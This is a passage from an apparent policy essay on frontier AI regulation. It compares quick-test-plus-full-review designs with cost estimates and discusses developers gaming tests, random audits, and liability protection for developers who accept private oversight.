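The last design does best by a wide margin because most models wait only three days. This estimate assumes that the quick tests flag 80% of harmful models and 10% of harmless ones, and that the full review catches half of the harmful models sent to it. Even if the quick tests flagged only 20% of harmful models, the benefit would be $50 million and the cost about $35 million. However, developers could game the quick tests, as the start-up founder Siméon Campos warned in June, so the reviewer would need to change the questions often. It should also fully review a random sample of the models that pass, to find out what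 the quick tests miss.

Lighter schemes can also use liability, as in the duty of care that Senate negotiators discussed. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes protecting developers who accept private oversight from lawsuits over users' misuse. Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2013) offer some economic support for such a trade in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, arguing that unpredictable courts discourage useful activity and that companies which meet a safety standard should sometimes face smaller penalties or none.

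Complete protection from liability would go too far for frontier models, because a review can easily miss something the developer knew about. The private-governance proposal also considers a milder version, in which courts would presume that a participating developer had acted properly unless a victim proved otherwise. Developers would then still have some incentive to look for problems after the review.
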